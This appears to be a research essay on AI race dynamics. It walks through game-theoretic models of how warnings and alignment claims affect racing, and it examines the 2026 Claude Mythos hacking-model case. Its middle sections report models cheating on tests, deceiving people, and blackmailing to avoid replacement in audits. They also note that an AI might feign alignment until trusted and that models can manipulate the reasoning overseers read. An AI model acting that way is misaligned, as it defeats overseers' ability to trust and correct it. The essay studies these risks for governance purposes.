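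But an accident would probably teach people more about how likely misalignment is than about how bad it would be. If everyone's π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the point at which players deploy would only double, from 6.25 to 12.5, so Tan's pessimistic conclusion would mostly hold. Whose AI caused the accident could matter more. An accident with the rival's AI would make a player trust the rival less and increase the saviour premium, while an accident with the player's own AI could make the premium negative. For example, if D is 1,000 and a player thinks its own AGI has a 75% chance of being aligned, against 80% for the rival's, the premium would be −50, giving the player less reason to deploy first.

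Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were bad enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could do this by making the leader privately liable. A developer would have to put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any disaster, since nobody would be left to collect it after extinction. Because only the leader would pay, the penalty wouldn't cancel out.

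The liability would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as somebody who cared equally about both players, because each player would lose D in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help a little. In the example above, a liability of 100 would raise the point of deployment from 6.25 to 31.25, still far below 256.25.

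The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on some of the gains. With the same numbers, the loser's share would have to be about 49% to match the effect of full liability. A share of 25% would raise the point of deployment only to 12.5. The split has to be almost equal because, in these examples, deploying takes so little compared with the value of winning that even a modest advantage justifies it. A rival that expects the winner to dominate it would also have to believe the promise to share.

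### Before the race has started

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, models how a large enough catastrophe can deter a race. Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one has a chance x, below one half, of getting AGI first. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same loss from the danger this creates.

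A country that accelerates while the other stays cautious improves its prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If the shared cost is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which neither would gain by being the first to abandon caution. For example, suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3. One country's payoffs are then:

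| Its choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | Stays cautious | 50 | 50 |
| Accelerate | Stays cautious | 60 | 40 |
| Stay cautious | Accelerates | 20 | 0 |
| Accelerate | Accelerates | 40 | 20 |

A warning that raised the shared loss from 10 to 30 would give each country a reason to stay cautious as long as the other did. But if its rival is accelerating, a country does better by 20 if it accelerates too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30. The catastrophe cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. Tan explains the difference similarly, saying that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one.

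A country usually can't be sure which of these situations it is in. In the example, accelerating gains it 20 if its rival is also accelerating, and 20 minus the shared cost if its rival is cautious. It should therefore stay cautious if the chance that its rival is cautious is greater than 20 divided by the shared cost. That chance must be above two-thirds if the shared cost is 30, but only above 2% if the shared cost is 1,000. So a worse catastrophe can deter a country that is nearly certain its rival is accelerating, but not one that is completely certain.

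Beliefs about the other side are very important, because a government might accept a warning in full and still accelerate if it thinks its rival dismissed it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify that others are holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and think cooperation is achievable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma that leads them to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes matters worse, while adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

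*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely a catastrophe has to be to deter a race. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence can't work for AGI because building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back couldn't retaliate if its rival secretly built an aligned superintelligence. Ash thought an agreement would therefore require a chance of doom "well north of 50%".

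According to the post, building AGI alone is a worse bet than nobody building it if the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. Above that level the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which everybody does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers nine times a conservative figure and notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

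This threshold depends on the size of the prize but not on how terrible it would be to lose, because nobody loses if neither side builds. If D is 1,000 and W is 100, the threshold is about 9%, so a warning that persuaded both countries the risk was 20% would make a mutual pause stable. If the same warning also tripled W to 300, the threshold would rise to 23%, and each country would still want to build while the other paused. One reader commented that W may be very large for individual leaders, who could hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death.

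A warning that AGI is imminent could undermine restraint even if it contained no new information about the prize. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it, AGI might arrive in any round, and ordinary AI progress brings some benefit in the meantime. When the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared loss, better returns from cautious development can still hold the countries back, but only if AGI seems far enough away. Suppose accelerating is worth 20 and the shared loss is 10. Caution then needs to yield only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 10 more if the chance is 50%.

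### Why the models disagree

The biggest disagreement is about whether the rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that a country facing a determined rival adds only slightly to the risk by joining in. They take no position on what the country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody could be certain of that. In their view, racing makes the rival more likely to race, partly by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. If they are right, a country's d should include the risk it adds by provoking its rival, and might be much larger than the risk from its own laboratories.

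In the paper's table with a reduced payoff for racing alone, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. Racing never leaves it worse off, so the case for restraint depends on being able to influence the rival. The paper suggests deterrence, international agreements and verification as ways to do this.

Whether a belief in catastrophe deters a race also depends on whether a second racer adds risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration is enough to create the whole shared cost, but they recognise that the game would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one. In the earlier example, suppose the shared cost is 30 if one country accelerates and 55 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get −5 by accelerating and 0 by staying cautious. It would do better to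 stay cautious whatever its rival did, so neither country would need to trust the other.

The LessWrong post and Tan's model both leave out this possibility by assuming that the first AGI decides the outcome. In a discussion under the post, its author said that if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, both sides might prefer to pause whatever the other did. The range of risks over which this would hold depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause doom. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is doubtful if rivals stay close behind.

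Tan's cancellation also requires the rival to deploy at about the same time and with the same chance of success. If the rival is years behind, waiting gives the leader time to make its AGI safer. Tan accepts this, and thinks reliable monitoring could let a leader with a long lead put safety first. But a side that learns through monitoring that its rival is about to finish could deploy something unsafe out of fear.

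Armstrong and colleagues found that information about the teams' skill can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows its own or its rival's skill to about 67% when both teams know both. Abraham and colleagues want a way to verify that a rival is keeping a promise to hold back, which needn't reveal how skilled the rival is. Warnings about AGI often include estimates of how close the leading developers are to building it, and those estimates could encourage a race even among people who take the danger seriously.

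## What claims of progress on alignment tell a would-be racer

People who warn about loss of control generally want more alignment research and welcome signs that it is working. But an aligned system does what its developers or users intend, so news of progress also suggests, as warnings of danger alone do not, that a government or company could build AGI and stay in charge of it.

In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed several ways alignment research could do harm. It might give people "a false sense of security", leading them to think the problem is closer to solved than it is and move on to other things. It might also make them more confident that they can control their AIs, and so more likely to go ahead. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a group of people could use better control over AI to seize power. Karnofsky agreed, but he still thinks AI safety is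 a great cause to work in.

### How a claim can bring a government into the race

The government in the earlier example stays out of the race because it expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if its rival races alone (p) and thinks joining would add 15 percentage points (d). It values the prize at 100, a catastrophe at −1,000 and joining itself at −5, and it has an even chance of winning.

A leading AI company then announces that it knows how to align AGI. The government believes this and lowers p to 0.05 and d to 0.02. Its gain from joining becomes

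(1 − 0.05 − 0.02) × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 21.5

so it joins. The chance of catastrophe now depends on whether the company was right:

| | Government stays out | Government joins |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | 5% | 7% |
| The method doesn't work | 20% | 35% |

If the claim is true, the total risk falls from 20% to 7%. If it is false, the risk rises to 35%, because the government has entered a race that is as dangerous as it had feared.

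The fall to 7%, though, comes from the method, not from the government's confidence in it. If the rival was going to use the method anyway and the method works, the risk would have been 5% with the government still out. For such a rival, the announcement adds 2 percentage points of risk if the method works and 15 if it doesn't. The announcement can reduce the risk only if it gives the method to a rival that would otherwise have gone without it. In that case, it lowers the expected risk as long as the method has a better than 54% chance of working.

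The government itself should be harder to convince. With these numbers, it should join only if it is at least 85% sure that the claim is true, because it loses much more by acting on a false claim than it gains by acting on a true one. But if the prize were worth 300 instead of 100, being about a third sure would be enough. So a warning that has made AGI look more valuable can also lead a government to act on a claim about alignment that it doubts.

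The government's beliefs about its own project matter most. If it lowered p to 0.05 but still thought that joining would add 15 points, it would lose 115 by joining. If it lowered only d, to 0.02, it would gain 14. A would-be racer therefore learns more from hearing that anyone who uses the leading company's methods can control their systems than from hearing that the company controls its own.

Exaggerating a real advance can cancel most of its benefit. Suppose the method actually lowers p to 0.10 and d to 0.08. A government that knew this would still stay out, because it would lose 44 by joining, and the risk would fall from 20% to 10%. If the company claims 0.05 and 0.02 instead, the government joins and the risk is 18%, almost as high as it was before the method existed.

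A company can also be badly wrong without exaggerating. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to act as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Researchers who tested such an AI would find little bad behaviour and could sincerely announce that it was aligned.

### When safety progress encourages more risk

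Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* mentions seat belts and bicycle helmets, where the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. The group's web app is an interactive version of a model in which companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same system at less risk or a more capable one at the old risk. Competition pushes companies towards the more capable system and can cancel the whole safety benefit.

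How much a safety improvement helps depends on how careful the companies were beforehand. A reckless company that is already building the most capable system it can has little room to take on more risk, so the improvement makes it safer. A careful company has been holding back, and a small improvement may encourage it to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation expects only the largest improvements to be sure to help in that case.

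In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a safety improvement can make disaster more likely overall. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The first state to succeed wins, and a disaster hurts both.

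In one example, the states are only moderately hostile and one is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state uses that version until it has fully mastered the technology. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. So an advance that cut the risk of each use from 21% to 16% would lead both states to stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster would go up. The overall risk is lowest when the technology is either very safe or so dangerous that both states leave it alone.

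In Stafford and colleagues' model, states that are more hostile will deploy the powerful version at higher levels of risk. Making that version safer is therefore more likely to help, because these states have less restraint for safety research to weaken. Greater hostility still never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it.

Progress seems much more likely to lose part of its benefit than to backfire this badly. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in its model the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the rule for deciding who wins would need a particular form. Stafford and his coauthors also use only three levels of knowledge, which makes states change their behaviour in jumps. In the small model of one government's choice, a true claim raises the total risk only if the method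 helps newcomers much more than it helps the rival. For example, if p fell from 0.20 to 0.19 while d fell from 0.15 to 0.03, the government would join and the risk would rise to 22%.

Announcements about alignment often also contain news about capabilities, because a company can't easily describe how it made a model safe without describing the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied the effects of such news in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They added luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the highest score no longer guarantees victory. In their model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, a race in which both sides' capabilities are public is safer than one in which each side knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

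They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Caution then still lowers a state's chance of winning but does less to prevent a disaster, so the state takes less care. An alignment claim could therefore increase the danger by attracting a newcomer who runs risky tests, even if the newcomer never wins.

Safety measures might backfire even without rivals. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that safety measures could likewise postpone the first serious AI failure until AI is powerful enough to do much more damage. Anyone who claims to have solved alignment denies that the fall is certain. The philosophers answer that safety would have to improve faster than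 the danger grows, while still depending on fallible people and equipment. Their argument gives another reason to distrust partial solutions that people treat as complete, whether or not anyone concludes that AGI is a prize worth racing for.

### What the laboratories have said

In 2025 and 2026, people at the leading laboratories often combined good news about present models with doubts about future ones. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave one of the clearest examples on 22 January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) called himself more optimistic than he had ever been. He had been nervous earlier in 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, were cheating on tests and deceiving people.

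Leike's main evidence was automated auditing. One AI tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved as well. Leike concluded that simple interventions work very well. After his team added some training data aimed at one type of misbehaviour, including blackmail to avoid being replaced, the rate of that misbehaviour fell to essentially zero.

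He also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. Once models do things that people can't follow, many current methods will no longer work as they do now, and he called this harder problem unsolved. He wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than solve the problem directly. A government that believed him could conclude that the way to control superintelligence is to build very capable AI first.

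In a footnote to the same essay, Leike points out that if it is easy to steer a model towards good behaviour, it is also easy to steer it towards something malicious, and that an equally capable "evil version of Claude" would be pretty easy to make. Somebody who wants AGI in order to dominate others needs it to be obedient rather than kind, so evidence that developers can shape a model's behaviour at will encourages them too.

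*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". On 30 March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* observed that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Readers can easily miss that qualification. A company can truthfully report that each model is better aligned than the last while the risk from building the next one goes up.

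Optimism had already changed what some specialists did or believed. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. This is close to what Karnofsky had feared five months earlier, though Garriga-Alonso may be right. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. A smaller fall was enough to bring a government into the race in the worked example, although d also fell there. Transformer points out that even 5% might make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

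By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was much gloomier about the pace of development. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that the company's new GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Jakub Pachocki's reasons help explain what "better aligned" leaves out. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, which works on average but may fail in situations that training didn't cover. They can also try to build on the decent attitudes a model picks up from human writing, but if they then train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to bend its respectable-sounding thoughts to fit those goals. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki says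 this check is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without it.

He also says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Those defences require AI that is both powerful and aligned. He warns that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness, but a government could use the same argument to justify its own programme, and the argument would sound much more convincing if alignment seemed to be going well.

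The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI's capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it.

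This may well be true, and it encourages developers to be careful. But most developers consider themselves careful. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could take Amodei's point as a reason to think d is small or even negative.

Amodei also uses the possibility of safe AI as a reason to continue. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that "it is possible to build AI safely". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, so by his public account the company's decision to keep building depends on a belief about alignment.

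That belief is in dispute. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

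### Whether to keep good news quiet

Keeping progress on alignment secret might attract fewer racers, but other developers would then have to do without it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that one of the best things a safety-minded company can do is invent cheap safety measures and get its competitors to adopt them. In the small model, this lowers p.

If developers will race regardless, real progress on alignment is almost entirely beneficial. Tan finds that premature deployment does less harm as safety research nears completion. In the earlier example from his model, if research raised the chance of alignment from 80% to 99%, the value at which players deploy AGI would fall from 6.25 to about 5, while the value at which the risk is worth taking would fall from 256.25 to about 15. Players would deploy slightly sooner, but they would very rarely take a terrible risk.

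So the case for secrecy depends on whether anyone important is still holding back from the race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, and that they work on the safety of less powerful versions of a technology, so that states have a reason to choose those. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep to the pact without anyone enforcing it.

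Some alignment methods would be hard to share without also making AGI a more valuable prize. Pachocki says progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers and was key to creating the early AI assistants. A developer who publishes a method like that helps everyone build systems that are more useful as well as safer.

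An easier option is for a company to publish exactly what it did, which models it tested and where the method failed, without announcing that alignment is nearly solved. Rivals still get the method, and a government considering joining the race gets a realistic estimate of d. In the example of the exaggerated advance, this is the difference between a 10% risk and an 18% risk.

### Whether bad news would deter anyone

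If optimism about alignment attracts racers, publicising pessimism should deter some of them. It would deter the government in the worked example, which stays out as long as it expects its entry to add a lot of risk. But it might not deter a government that thinks it is already in a race because, as Tan argues, even a low chance of controlling AGI is better than the zero chance left to whoever comes second.

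A government could also disbelieve the pessimists. Amodei says Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. A company that calls alignment unsolved while training its next model invites disbelief, because an official in another country can reasonably give more weight to the company's actions than to its warnings.

Actions that set a company back should be more convincing than statements. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival might see it as evidence that the problem is serious, or as a chance to catch up.

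Pessimism about controlling AI can also make it seem more powerful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The headline called the models "too powerful to ever release". A foreign government could conclude that even the best laboratories are losing control and that it would do no better. It could also conclude that two American companies already have something extraordinary, which they can keep using internally even if they never release it.

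## Warnings about misuse compared with warnings about loss of control

The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who worried about unreleased models in November 2026 mainly feared that people were losing the ability to control them. In April, Anthropic had warned about misuse instead. It considered a model called Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to everyone, and much of the US government soon wanted the model.

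### Four kinds of warning

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use, accidents at careless organisations, rogue AIs, and competition that pushes people into deploying unsafe systems. Competition mostly makes the other three more likely, so it doesn't need its own row in the table below.

Hendrycks and his coauthors classify using AI to concentrate power as malicious use. It belongs in a separate row because the culprit could be a government or company with every legal right to use the system, so keeping AI away from criminals wouldn't prevent it.

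| Danger | What the AI must be able to do | Does it obey its user? | Who would gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Work well enough that people rely on it where a failure would be disastrous, such as in a power grid | Usually, until it malfunctions | Nobody |
| Misuse | Give its user a harmful skill that few people have, such as expert hacking | Yes | Attackers, including states, and sometimes defenders |
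| Seizure of power by a small group | Replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation a ruler normally needs | Yes, even if most people object | The group, at everyone else's expense |
| Loss of control | Escape from people or overcome their efforts to stop it | No, or only until it can safely disobey | Nobody for long |

Warnings about accidents do the least to make AGI seem worth racing for, because they describe a system failing, and that system needn't be especially powerful. Chernobyl, one of the precedents that Hendrycks and his coauthors cite, didn't make nuclear reactors more appealing.

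A warning that a small group could seize power affects people differently depending on whether they expect to be in the group. A president who hears that AGI could enforce orders that soldiers would refuse learns of an opportunity, and also that a foreign rival or the head of an AI company might seize it first. Most other people learn only of a threat, and have good reason to demand limits on whoever controls the system.

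Warnings about misuse imply that AI would work for whoever has it, but not everyone wants what it could do. At least 15 countries had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the bigger risk now may come from groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world and released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A government that hears AI could help such a cult make a virus has little reason to want the same help. Governments have much more reason to want help with hacking, since they already break into one another's networks and need to protect their own.

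Having a hacking tool can even make a government safer. In the earlier model of one government's choice, d is the risk that the government's own entry adds. A government that expects a 20% chance of catastrophe, values the prize at 100 and thinks its entry adds one percentage point of risk gains 24.5 by joining. If the tool would instead help it repair its networks and so reduce the risk by ten percentage points, its gain is 140, most of it from defence. A warning about loss of control raises the government's estimate of d.

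### The Claude Mythos case

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it did not plan to make its Mythos Preview model generally available. It wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws first.

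In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that the model's offensive and defensive abilities made it even more important for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It had been discussing those abilities with US officials.

Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

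Other parts of the government were asking for Mythos within nine days of the announcement, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Departments of Energy and the Treasury help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and they could use the model to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable. One official said the Energy Department was worried about a Chinese attack on the grid and didn't care about the Pentagon's quarrel.

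The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones, already had Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out, the department was using Anthropic's tools more widely while arguing in court that they threatened national security. The NSA's British counterparts had access through their country's AI Security Institute. Nobody outside the NSA knew exactly how it was using Mythos at that stage, though most organisations with access were checking their own systems.

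At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service for government users such as the NSA. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order to help federal agencies get round the Pentagon's designation and obtain the model.

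A fear of misuse would explain the first objection but not the second, which treats Mythos as a scarce resource that the government should get first. Anthropic denied any shortage. In a statement in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), it said it was working with the government on shared priorities, including "America's lead in the AI race". On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company gave about 150 more organisations access, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

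A few days later, the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it to use and customise Mythos for offensive operations. The reasoning, according to *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware), was that America's adversaries would certainly use such models too, so getting ahead early was important. The Financial Times's sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation. Curry (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency had started by using the model on its own systems.

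Later in June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos 5. The controls shut out foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration lifted the ban on foreigners two weeks later without explanation. By July, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

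The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report from August, says senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could get into well-protected foreign networks. One senior official who had recently left said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another former official said "Panic set in" when the Pentagon realised that it had banned itself from using the model.

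Those officials were using the competition frame. They thought China might be only months from a similar model, so they concluded that the United States should use its own while it was ahead.

### Whether agencies responded to the warning or to the ability

An agency that had never heard warnings of danger might still have wanted Mythos after seeing what it could do. How likely this is depends a lot on how big an advance the model was.

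In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well an AI can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that several of the people who had thought the two models were equally good were looking at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

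The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations together recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, partly because Anthropic had offered $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had used them as intensively. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. But it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves defenders a lot of work.

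So the advance was real, and it was clearest in the skill most useful to an agency that wants to break into foreign networks. That makes the NSA's interest in offence easy to explain without the warning. The agency could also test the model itself. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's own testers had been using the model to check the security of internal networks. Even on the official's account, those tests gave the NSA better evidence than any press release.

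Intelligence agencies also had a practical reason to use Mythos. They didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, while Mythos could run on older ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says this supposedly made Mythos the only short-term solution. Officials had also admired Anthropic's models before Mythos existed. At the height of the feud, one Defense Department official told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

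The warning probably mattered more to the civilian agencies. They mainly needed to find weaknesses, a task for which the evidence of a leap was weaker. They were asking for the model in mid-April, two months before Epoch AI's review, so most must have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's account and its partners' statements. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also begun warning officials at least a month before the launch.

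An administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and succeeding. The official seems to have disliked the company and so is not a neutral source, but this account does describe how talk of danger made officials want the product. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), the head of a software security firm calls the model "a real technical advance" but says that what is known about its use in practice doesn't justify the response. If he is right, the warning may explain why the response was excessive.

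The ideal comparison would be an equally capable model whose developer gave no warning, but GPT-5.5 was less capable. Agencies tested other companies' most advanced cyber models alongside Mythos, which suggests they were interested in the ability regardless of which company built the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies and governments wanted these models so they could learn what they would face once attackers had them. That motive depends on both the ability and the warning.

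A misuse warning is largely a description of an ability, so the two are hard to separate. Anthropic couldn't have explained why it was withholding Mythos without revealing what Mythos was good at. Keeping quiet might have delayed interest from agencies that hadn't seen the model, but perhaps only by a few months.

Nobody can yet test whether AGI could disempower humanity, so officials have to judge that claim from arguments and from less capable systems. Mythos is therefore good evidence that governments will want a dangerous tool once they can see it work, but much weaker evidence that a warning alone would make them want one.

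The agencies also wanted to use an existing model, which is different from starting a programme to build a better one, but customers help pay for the next model. The Next Web reported that by late April Anthropic was considering funding offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, and that it planned to spend part of the money on the computing power Mythos needed.

A visible advantage can apparently encourage a rival both to race and to negotiate. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicted that Chinese companies would try harder to catch up, because China couldn't use Mythos to defend itself and would fear that the United States was using it to attack. It also predicted that the Chinese government would become more interested in negotiating. There were signs of this by August, when some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI, according to The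 Philadelphia Inquirer. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official who now teaches at Georgetown University, found them more willing to engage on AI than on nuclear weapons, and thought this was because they recognised an American lead.

### What misuse warnings are good for

People find misuse easier to believe in than loss of control, because terrorists and hackers already exist and a listener only has to imagine them with better tools. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026. Just Security mentions one case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used an Anthropic product against about 30 organisations but got into only a handful.

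A sceptic can also check some of the evidence for warnings about misuse. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and its maintainers have since fixed the flaw. There has been no comparable demonstration of an AI takeover. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *Claude Mythos #3* that people had ignored earlier warnings about hacking, but said that "key people believe it now" and that the major players seemed to be cooperating.

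Believing warnings about misuse matters because there are useful ways to respond. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, block harmful answers, and decide who gets access. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. A warning gives companies a reason to accept these measures and customers a reason to put up with the inconvenience.

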